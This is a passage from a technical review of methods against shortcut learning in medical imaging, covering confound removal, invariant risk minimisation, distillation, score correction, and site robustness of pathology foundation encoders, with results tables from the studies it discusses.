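The confound output learns to predict the confound, while the shared layers learn to make that prediction fail. A gradient reversal layer trains the shared layers this way by flipping the sign of the confound output's gradient before it reaches them. λ sets how strongly the method removes the confound.

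Predicting the label conflicts with ignoring the confound when the confound predicts the label. If disease and sex match in 95% of the training cases, features that identify the disease perfectly also identify the patient's sex 95% of the time. Removing all information about sex would therefore remove some information about the disease. The conflict disappears if the method removes only the information about sex that remains among patients with the same diagnosis. Veitch and colleagues derived this condition for cases where the label causes the input. Rebalancing the training data also removes the conflict.

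*A Confounding Factors-Inhibition Adversarial Learning Framework for Multi-site fMRI Mental Disorder Identification* (Wen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses an adversary to reduce the effect of site differences in recordings of brain activity. The method first computes a numerical profile of each site from the recordings, then trains the adversary to predict this profile from the disease features. The training objective is the disease loss plus α divided by the adversary's loss. This second term shrinks as the adversary gets worse, which limits the pressure to remove site information at the expense of the diagnosis.

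The network detected autism in the ABIDE collection with 75.6% accuracy, but the site was a weak confound there. At each of the 17 sites, between 39% and 57% of participants had autism, so always guessing the site's more common label would be right for only about 55% of people. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method would work when the site strongly predicts the diagnosis.

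Another approach is to split the features into two parts, one for the disease and one for the confound, and penalise dependence between them. Distance correlation measures this dependence by checking whether images that lie far apart in one part also lie far apart in the other. Mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other, and a second network has to estimate it during training. Both measures are zero only if the two parts are independent.

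### Three datasets with 95% alignment

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared these methods on three tasks:

- pleural effusion in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confound
- drusen, which are deposits under the retina, in eye scans, with an artificial image filter as the confound
- low or high handwritten digits, with thin or thick strokes as the confound

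In each training set, the confound matched the label in 95% of cases and both labels were about equally common. The researchers tested each network on the original test set with its natural mix, on a balanced set, and on an inverted set in which 95% of cases had combinations of confound and label that were rare in training. For the X-rays, the AUCs were the same on the original and balanced sets.

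| Method | Effusion, balanced | Effusion, inverted | Drusen, balanced | Drusen, inverted | Digits, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Adversarial training and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
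| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

For effusion, rebalancing produced nearly all of the improvement. Adding distance correlation raised the inverted AUC from 0.84 to 0.85, a smaller change than the 0.04 to 0.05 variation between training runs. Distance correlation barely helped without rebalancing, perhaps because penalising dependence conflicts with predicting two labels that nearly always match. But this doesn't fully explain the result, because mutual information reached 0.85 without rebalancing.

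Combining distance correlation with rebalancing had a clearer advantage with the artificial filter. The filter weakened a narrow band of fine detail throughout the eye scan, as a difference between machines might. None of the original test images had the filter, and every method had an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 on them, so the original test did not reveal the shortcut. On the inverted set, the combination reached 0.98 with almost no variation between runs, while rebalancing alone averaged 0.90 and varied by 0.09.

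Müller and Berens also checked whether the disease features still revealed the confound. They could identify a patient's sex from the effusion features with 67% accuracy after rebalancing alone, and with 54% accuracy when they added distance correlation. Guessing would give 50%. The two classifiers detected effusion about equally well, so the one trained with rebalancing alone hardly used the information about sex.

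A third measure of dependence, maximum mean discrepancy, did badly, with an inverted AUC of 0.49 for effusion. Müller and Berens suspect that it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler problem is that their version compares the overall distributions of the two parts. If both parts contained the same numbers, they would be completely dependent, but the penalty would be about zero.

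The benefit of correction depended on the strength of the confound. With the digits, no method clearly improved on ordinary training until the alignment exceeded 85%, and at 98% the best methods raised the inverted AUC by 0.25 to 0.30. With the eye scans, improvements began at around 90% to 93% and reached 0.40 to 0.50 at 98%. With the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. A developer therefore cannot tell from the alignment alone whether a correction is worthwhile.

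Training the X-ray network took 52 minutes with mutual information estimation, compared with three minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing and six for ordinary training. All the networks compressed each image to four numbers, two for the disease and two for the confound, so the ranking of methods may differ in larger networks. The benchmark also had only one confound per task, recorded for every training image.

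### Looking for what stays the same

Hospitals often know where an image came from but not which cues it contains. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposes a method (IRM) that needs only the source, which the paper calls the environment. IRM looks for features that let the same last layer predict as well as possible in every environment. It assumes that the intended signal has the same relation to the label everywhere, while the shortcut's relation varies.

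*Fishr* (2021) describes the standard test, which uses coloured digits. The classifier must distinguish low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matches the label in 90% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test. If the two training environments are equally large, colour is right 85% of the time in training, but its reliability differs between them, while that of shape does not. IRM should therefore reject colour. Using shape instead lowers accuracy by ten percentage points on data like the training data and raises it by 65 on the test.

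Other researchers found serious problems with the method:

- The original paper proves that IRM works for linear features, given enough environments. The number required grows with the number of parameters, and there is no such proof for nonlinear networks.
- *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a nonlinear classifier that agrees with the invariant one on all but a small share of the training cases. The objective can barely distinguish the two, although the constructed classifier can fail on new data.
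- Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that the practical version can miss the right features even on very simple problems, and then do worse than ordinary training. It is also highly sensitive to which cases happen to be in the sample.
- In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), IRM never did better than ordinary training on coloured digits, while turning the images grey solved the problem completely.

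Even a perfect version of invariant risk minimization (IRM) would handle site-level confounds better than task-level ones. If every hospital drains collapsed lungs equally often, the relation between drain and diagnosis is the same everywhere, so IRM would not stop a classifier from relying on the drain.

### Learning from a teacher trained on clean data

Rebalancing is impossible when the training data contain no exceptions to the link between the cue and the label. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) addresses this case with a small second dataset that is free of the cue. The method trains a teacher network on the clean images, then trains a student network on the large, confounded dataset to match both the labels and the teacher's predictions. Small classifiers attached to the intermediate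 layers of both networks are used to compare them at several depths.

The method was tested on detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, with either faint noise or a small square added to most images of one class. The teacher used a clean 20% of the data, and the cue matched the label in 95% of the student's training cases. The table shows how much the share of collapsed lungs detected differs between images where the cue matches the label and images where it doesn't, so lower is better.

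| Method | Noise | Square in a fixed place | Square in a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Group DRO | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| JTT | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Teacher and student | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary training on clean data | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When the cue matched the label perfectly, training the student to match five intermediate layers as well as the teacher's final output reduced the difference for noise from 0.83 to 0.38.

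The poor results for Group DRO and JTT are hard to interpret because both methods depend heavily on their settings, and the researchers used recommended settings without tuning them for these data. They also left out last-layer retraining, the most obvious alternative for a developer who already has a small clean set.

How clean the clean set must be depends on the cue. When 5% to 15% of the teacher's positive images contained a square in a random place, the student still did about as well as a network trained on clean data. When the cue was noise or a square in a fixed place, 5% was enough to make the student noticeably worse. Curators should therefore first remove the cues that are easiest for a network to detect.

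### Correcting the score instead of the features

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, question whether the features need to ignore the confound. Ordinary training tends to match a classifier's average score in each group to that group's disease rate in the training data. If collapsed lungs are more common among patients with drains, the classifier will give those patients higher scores. Kina and Petersen adjust the scores to what they would be if the disease were equally common in both groups.

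In odds, the adjustment for a known disease rate is:

new odds = old odds × (reference odds / odds of disease in the patient's group)

Suppose 75% of training patients with a drain and 25% of those without one have a collapsed lung, and the reference rate is 50%. The method divides the odds by 3 for patients with a drain and multiplies them by 3 for the others. A score of 0.60 with a drain becomes 0.33, and a score of 0.40 without one becomes 0.67, so the patient without a drain now has the higher score. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate correction curve for each group on validation data, weighted so that both classes count equally.

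The evaluation used two kinds of comparison. In aligned pairs, the patient with the collapsed lung has a drain and the healthy one does not. In misaligned pairs, it is the other way round.

| Classifier | Aligned AUC, before and after | Misaligned AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, fully trained | 0.995, 0.73 | 0.23, 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, encoder left unchanged | 0.89, 0.76 | 0.57, 0.87 |
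| MedImageInsight, encoder left unchanged | 0.90, 0.73 | 0.64, 0.89 |

The last two classifiers use pretrained encoders, so a correction that does not change the features is especially convenient for them. For the DenseNet-121, the correction also did better than retraining the last layer, which gave AUCs of 0.81 and 0.45.

A correction curve that always rises with the score can move patients with drains relative to patients without them, but it cannot change the order within either group. The DenseNet-121 could therefore reach 0.73 on both kinds of pair only because its scores already contained information about the disease, which supports the view that the shortcut had mostly damaged the final step. With the two encoders, the misaligned AUC ended up well above the aligned one, so the correction seems to have gone too far and made the absence of a drain count as a sign of disease.

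Each test set had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and disease, so an AUC of 0.73 has a 95% margin of roughly 0.14 either way. The researchers also used a classifier to decide which X-rays in this test showed drains, and kept only those it scored very high or very low.

Kina and Petersen also tried adding a training penalty for differences in average score between patients with and without drains who have the same diagnosis. With MedImageInsight, this gave AUCs of 0.77 and 0.89, which was better than correcting the scores afterwards on aligned pairs and about equal on misaligned ones. Combining the two methods worked slightly worse than the penalty alone, and the researchers could not explain why.

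### What the methods have to be told

| Method | Information needed to build it | Needs the confound for each new patient? | Main way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing, Group DRO | The confound for every training case | No | Too few or unusual exceptions |
| Adversarial training, split features | The confound for every training case | No | Removes part of the intended signal |
| Last-layer retraining | The confound for a small balanced set | No | Earlier layers have lost the signal |
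| IRM | The environment of every training case | No | The cue is equally reliable everywhere |
| Teacher and student | A small set free of the cue | No | An easy cue remains in the clean set |
| JTT | Group labels for tuning | No | Early errors are not the exceptions |
| Score correction | The confound for training or validation cases | Yes | Wrong group, or too strong a correction |

Ignoring a confound lowers accuracy wherever the confound still helps predict the label. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 91.4% but lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%, because most birds in that average had their usual background. For the DenseNet-121, score correction lowered the aligned AUC by 0.26. For effusion, by contrast, rebalancing raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.88 even on the original test set, where sex was little help in predicting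 the label. With score correction, a hospital can choose the trade-off explicitly by setting the reference rate to match its own patients.

Developers who don't know the confound can still balance the class labels, which requires no further information. In tests by Idrissi and colleagues, this gave an average worst-group accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 74.1% for JTT, although both methods used group labels for tuning. Other methods try to discover the groups without any such labels, and recent comparisons such as *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) put them in a separate category. *SAGE* reports that one of them, Discover and Cure, reached 88.7% on Waterbirds. But a hospital with an unknown confound cannot measure worst-group accuracy to check whether such a method has worked.

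A small set of carefully examined cases is worth the effort, even if labelling the whole collection would be too expensive. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using such cases to train the last layer as well as to choose settings. Some should stay out of training, to test whether the correction worked. Müller and Berens warn that a network may switch to another shortcut once the first no longer helps, so the test should cover other plausible cues.

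## Do corrected and pretrained models hold up at new sites?

Most tests of correction methods rearrange data from sources that the developers already have. An inverted test set, for example, can show that a classifier no longer depends on one recorded confound. But a new hospital may have different scanners, patients and doctors' habits all at once, as well as cues that no training site had, so a correction that succeeds on rearranged data can still fail there.

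### Early tests at held-out sites

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a shared benchmark for methods meant to work on data from new sources. It covers seven image collections, each drawn from several sources, and holds sources out of training in turn. When every method had the same network and the same tuning effort, none beat ordinary training on the pooled data by more than about one percentage point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. If developers choose them using data from the held-out source, results on that source no longer show how well the method works on a new one.

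*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of benchmarks, includes Camelyon17, which tests whether models can detect tumour in small images of lymph nodes from a new hospital. Three hospitals are used for training, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. Models trained in the ordinary way were 93.2% accurate on new images from the training hospitals and 70.3% accurate at the test hospital. Group DRO reached 68.4% there, IRM 64.2%, and CORAL, which makes the features from different sites statistically alike, 59.5%. Accuracy varied by six to eight points between training runs, so the order of the methods is uncertain, but none of the three clearly helped. The drop from 93.2% also overstates the effect of changing hospitals, because that figure was measured on images from the same slides as the training images.

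### Fairness at home and elsewhere

Corrections for patient traits face the same difficulty. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* describes 3,456 networks trained on chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training and five other methods, including Group DRO and adversarial training. Its main measure of fairness was the difference between two patient groups in the share of sick patients a network missed. For enlarged hearts, ordinary networks had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those under 40. Some corrected networks closed this gap with a similar overall AUC.

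The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness was less consistent. Across 16 combinations of finding and trait, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere ranged from −0.50 to 0.98. It was negative in five combinations and weakly positive in three.

Moving a network to a new hospital can open a gap in error rates between men and women. One network trained on Californian X-rays wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate in California. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

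The researchers compared eight rules for choosing a network without data from the new hospital, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, finding and trait. Choosing the network whose features revealed the least about the trait worked better than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. Adversarial training, which removes information about the trait from the features, gave the smallest average gap elsewhere. One possible reason the Boston gap is a weaker guide is that equal error rates there can come from two effects that cancel out, and those effects may not cancel out at a new hospital.

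The evidence for these selection rules is weaker than the reported *p*-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, suggest. These *p*-values seem to come from comparing 1,000 random resamplings of the same 42 results, and more resampling would shrink them even without data from new patients. For the label "no finding", two kinds of fairness also conflicted, since networks with more equal error rates across groups had risk estimates whose accuracy differed more between groups.

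### When a second hospital makes things worse

Adding hospitals to the training data helped classifiers to some extent at new hospitals in the British COVID-19 data, but it can also make them worse. In *When More is Less*, Compton and Zhang (2023) compared networks trained on one hospital with networks trained on two, using four public chest X-ray collections and nine labels. In 43% of cases, the network trained on two hospitals had lower worst-group accuracy over both hospitals, although its training data resembled the test data more closely. Compton and Zhang attribute this to the correlation between hospital and disease that pooling creates. Balancing the data removed the problem in some cases but not all.

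An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 50% of patients at hospital A and 5% at hospital B are sick, and a sign in the X-ray is ten times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. A network trained only on A gives every patient with the sign a risk of 91%. A network trained on both hospitals can identify X-rays from B, and gives patients there with the sign a risk of 34%. With a threshold of 50%, the second network misses sick patients at B whom the first would have detected.

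But 34% is the correct risk at B, so some of the losses may come from using the same threshold at two hospitals with different disease rates. A lower threshold at B would flag those patients.

### Brain scans from sites left out

Leave-one-site-out tests have since become common in brain imaging. Wang and colleagues, who derived the formula for site-specific age effects, used such tests to evaluate their method, CORE. It starts from how closely the activity of each pair of brain regions rises and falls together. After correcting for age, sex and head movement site by site, CORE keeps only the connections that differ between patients and healthy people in a consistent direction across the training sites. These are the average AUCs at the left-out sites for CORE and four of the methods compared with it:

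| Collection and condition | Plain graph network | IRM | CORAL | BrainOOD | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABIDE, autism | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| REST-meta-MDD, depression | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| SRPBS, depression | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| ABCD, ADHD | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The general-purpose methods, IRM and CORAL, did no better than a plain network in any row, much as in the earlier benchmarks. BrainOOD and CORE, both designed for brain networks, did better, but CORE beat BrainOOD by only 0.02 or 0.03.

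Other choices mattered more. When the researchers used a different atlas to divide the ABIDE brains into regions, the plain network's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.50, while CORE's fell only to 0.65. CORE also had an AUC of 0.66 on one depression collection and 0.92 on the other, so a good result on one set of left-out sites doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

### Do pretrained encoders escape the problem?

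A pretrained encoder can still capture site differences, even though it learns from far more images than any single disease study could collect. Developers train it without labels, then use its outputs as features for many small classifiers. Unlabelled training rewards an encoder for capturing any recurring pattern. A laboratory's stain recurs as reliably as a type of tissue, and it has already served as a shortcut in The Cancer Genome Atlas. Pathology has the most detailed measurements of whether pretraining reduces this vulnerability, and several pathology encoders have learned from more than a million slides.

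de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, compared ten encoders on 2,000 small images, called tiles, from five cancer types and five medical centres in that archive. For each tile, they found the 50 tiles with the most similar features. Their Robustness Index is the number of these neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same centre, with both counts added up over all tiles. A value above 1 means that cancer type influences similarity more than the centre does.

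Only one encoder, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had the lowest value mentioned in the paper's discussion, 0.74. De Jong and colleagues also traced the errors of a classifier that gives each tile the most common label among its neighbours. With Phikon-v2, when the classifier chose the wrong cancer type, more than 95% of the closest neighbours that led to the error came from the tile's own centre, compared with the 20% expected if the centre had no influence.

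PathoROB, a later benchmark by Kömen and colleagues, covers 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 centres. It keeps the name Robustness Index but changes the formula, so values from the two versions are not comparable. Suppose that of a tile's 50 neighbours, 30 match it in both cancer type and centre, five only in cancer type, ten only in centre and five in neither. The original index divides the number that match in cancer type by the number that match in centre, which gives (30 + 5)/(30 + 10), or 0.88. PathoROB ignores the neighbours that match in both or neither, because they don't show whether cancer type or centre made them similar. Its index, which runs from 0 to 1, is 5/(5 + 10), or 0.33.

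*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues found values between 0.463 and 0.877 for 20 encoders. Standardising the stain and correcting the features for batch effects, even together, did not eliminate the loss of performance across centres.

### One tile through the margin

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out a weakness in PathoROB's index. On its Camelyon data, the index uses only the 11 nearest neighbours of each tile, and most of these are uninformative because they match the tile in both tissue and centre. Depending on the encoder, 54% to 90% of tiles have no informative neighbour and drop out of the score, so the index compares encoders on different tiles.

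Their alternative, CRoMa, searches further out until it has found enough informative neighbours for every tile. It uses two average distances:

- *a*, to the five nearest tiles with the same tissue type from another centre
- *b*, to the five nearest tiles with a different tissue type from the same centre

The margin of the tile is:

(*b* − *a*)/(*b* + *a*)

Suppose the five tumour tiles from hospital B nearest to a tumour tile from hospital A lie at distances of 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28, so their average, *a*, is 0.24. The five nearest normal tiles from hospital A lie at 0.12, 0.14, 0.16, 0.18 and 0.20, so their average, *b*, is 0.16. The margin is (0.16 − 0.24)/(0.16 + 0.24), or −0.20. It is negative because the encoder places this tumour tile closer to normal tissue from its own hospital than to tumours from the other one. If the two averages were swapped, the margin would be +0.20.

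Grisi and colleagues calculated this margin for 20 pathology encoders on 20,400 Camelyon tiles, with equal numbers of tumour and normal tiles from two centres. They also measured how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier identified the tissue and the centre from each encoder's features. The table shows nine of the encoders and, in the last row, a comparison encoder trained on everyday photographs. A tile counts as centre-dominated if its margin is zero or below.

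| Encoder | Parameters | Accuracy for tissue | Accuracy for centre | Median margin | Centre-dominated tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 632 million | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 86 million | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 1.13 billion | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| H0-mini | 86 million | 96.9% | 92.6% | 0.17 | 18.0% |
| H-optimus-0 | 1.1 billion | 98.2% | 96.5% | 0.05 | 31.5% |
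| UNI | 307 million | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Hibou-B | 86 million | 97.3% | 99.9% | −0.09 | 73.7% |
| Phikon-v2 | 307 million | 95.4% | 99.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 307 million | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (photographs) | 86 million | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

Across the 20 pathology encoders, accuracy in identifying the centre ranged from 91% to 100%, and the share of centre-dominated tiles ranged from 9% to 99%. Twelve of the 20 had a larger share of these tiles than the encoder trained on photographs. Training on pathology slides improved tumour recognition, but in these twelve it also made the centre more prominent relative to the tissue.

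The encoders did better on PathoROB's other data. Only one had a negative median margin on four cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas, and none did on tissue from the oesophagus. But on every dataset, each encoder's worst tenth of tiles had a negative average margin.

For ranking encoders, CRoMa adds little to simpler measures. Its ranking on Camelyon had a correlation of 0.95 with PathoROB's index and −0.94 with the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier at identifying the centre. The second correlation is compatible with the finding that a readable cue need not influence a classifier. A linear layer can pick out even a faint difference between centres, but a nearest-neighbour classifier can identify the centre only if centres differ strongly compared with everything else in the features. CRoMa's advantage over the simpler measures is its score for each tile, which lets developers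 look for the kinds of tissue where the centre dominates.

### What the scores predict

A low margin matters only if classifiers built on the encoder make more mistakes. To test whether they do, Grisi and colleagues used PathoROB's procedure to train linear classifiers on each encoder's features. They gradually strengthened the link between centre and label in the training data, from none to a perfect match, while keeping the training set size and overall mix of labels constant. They tested each classifier on balanced tiles from the training centres and on tiles from centres left out of training.

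They measured losses relative to chance. If accuracy on a two-class task falls from 0.95 to 0.792, the classifier loses 35% of its advantage over guessing. If accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.50, the classifier loses all of that advantage, although raw accuracy falls by about 17% in both cases. The final score averages the loss relative to chance over all strengths of the link.

Encoders with higher median margins lost less. These are the rank correlations between margin and retained performance:

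| Data | Training centres | New centres |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| The Cancer Genome Atlas, four cancer types | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Oesophagus | 0.93 | 0.77 |

PathoROB's index predicted losses at the training centres about equally well. The margin therefore predicts well how easily a classifier learns a shortcut that researchers have planted, but it is less reliable for predicting performance at new centres, where the stains and patients are also unfamiliar.

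A small test on prostate biopsies shows that an encoder can capture more of a confound and still be more accurate on new data. Ebbert and Della Corte used nine slides from nine patients at one hospital, with the slide standing in for the site, and asked classifiers to distinguish healthy tissue from different grades of cancer. HistoEncoder, which was trained only on prostate tissue, had the features that best identified the slide (90.3% accuracy), but it also classified tissue most accurately on slides left out of training (59.7%). Virchow2's features identified the slide less accurately (81.0%), and its accuracy on new slides was only 47.2%. An encoder can be nearly free of a confound and still lack the features that a task requires. With only nine slides, though, the order of the encoders could easily change.

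### Larger encoders

Parameter counts explain little of the variation in the Camelyon table. H0-mini was trained to imitate the outputs of H-optimus-0 and has less than a tenth of its parameters, yet it has a higher margin and fewer centre-dominated tiles. Hibou-L is larger than Hibou-B and does worse. But GenBio-PathFM, one of the largest models, has the smallest share of centre-dominated tiles.

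Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) studied model size more systematically in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*. They altered tissue images in 11 ways, such as adding noise, blurring them or changing the stain, and measured the average AUC as the alterations grew stronger. Across twelve pathology encoders and two older networks, robustness improved with size up to roughly 300 to 600 million parameters, then levelled off. They also grouped similar images and tested each classifier on a group unlike its training images, and again found only a weak correlation between size and AUC (0.22).

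These simulated changes are a poor substitute for a real change of hospital, because an encoder can be robust to noise and blur and still arrange its features by hospital. Phikon-v2 was among the most robust encoders to the alterations that Yajnik and colleagues applied, yet 93% of its Camelyon tiles were centre-dominated.

The amount of training data may matter more for robustness than model size. Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of data and robustness. But more data is not enough by itself. H0-mini, which was trained on about 6,000 slides with a robust encoder as its teacher, is more robust than Hibou-L, which was trained on over a million.

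### Fine-tuning against stain and scanner

Developers can also retrain an existing encoder to ignore differences in stain and scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes one such method, SPECTRA, which uses a public dataset called PLISM. One laboratory stained near-identical slices of 46 tissue types with 13 procedures and scanned each on seven machines. The images are aligned, so the same 16,278 locations appear in all 91 combinations of stain and scanner.

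At each training step, SPECTRA takes tiles from the same 900 locations in two of these combinations. Given a tile from the first combination, the encoder has to find the tile from the same location among the 900 in the second. These 900 tiles all share one stain and one scanner, so the encoder can only use the tissue to find the match. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only small added components with less than 5% as many parameters.

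A few months earlier, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, had fine-tuned ten encoders and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. They released two of the encoders but had not described their training method by September 2026, as the SPECTRA paper points out. For the five encoders that both teams fine-tuned, the results are very close:

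| Encoder | Index before | After Filiot and colleagues' method | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The SPECTRA figures make the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers used the same index to decide when to stop training. Filiot and colleagues did test at new sites, since none of the five Camelyon hospitals contributed to their fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, an automatic grouping of Phikon-v2's features partly matched the hospitals and was unrelated to whether a tile contained tumour. Afterwards the reverse was true. The older Phikon encoder improved less, rising only from 0.01 to 0.24 on the Camelyon part of the benchmark.

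The same experiment suggests that the hospital signature comes at least partly from the scanner. Three of the five hospitals used the same scanner model, and those three formed a single cluster in Phikon-v2's features before fine-tuning. A new hospital may therefore be a much easier test if its scanner model was in the training data.

On average, fine-tuning did not erase useful information about the tissue. Filiot and colleagues report a 43% gain in overall performance, but that figure is based on the encoders' rankings, and the underlying scores rose much less. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. SPECTRA raised the AUC on 38 slide-level tasks by a similarly modest 0.009 to 0.038.

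On one set of tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas, however, SPECTRA lowered the score in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five percentage points. Each hospital code in that archive belongs to a single cancer type, so an encoder that ignores the hospital should score lower. But the score would also fall if fine-tuning had removed real information about the tumours, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* does not establish the cause. A test on the same cancer types from hospitals outside the archive could help to identify it.

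The predicted probabilities also became less accurate for four of the seven encoders that SPECTRA modified. Few developers would notice such a change. Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed 705 studies of adapted medical models, and only ten reported any evidence on calibration or uncertainty.

Neither fine-tuning study repeated the experiment with planted shortcuts, so it is unclear how much a higher index protects the classifiers built on these encoders. Grisi and colleagues found their correlations across different encoders, and raising one encoder's score by fine-tuning may not reduce its losses to the same degree. SPECTRA's matching task also does not train the encoder to ignore task-level confounds. For example, classifiers can use tumour grade to predict a mutation, and the grade is the same whichever machine scans the slide.
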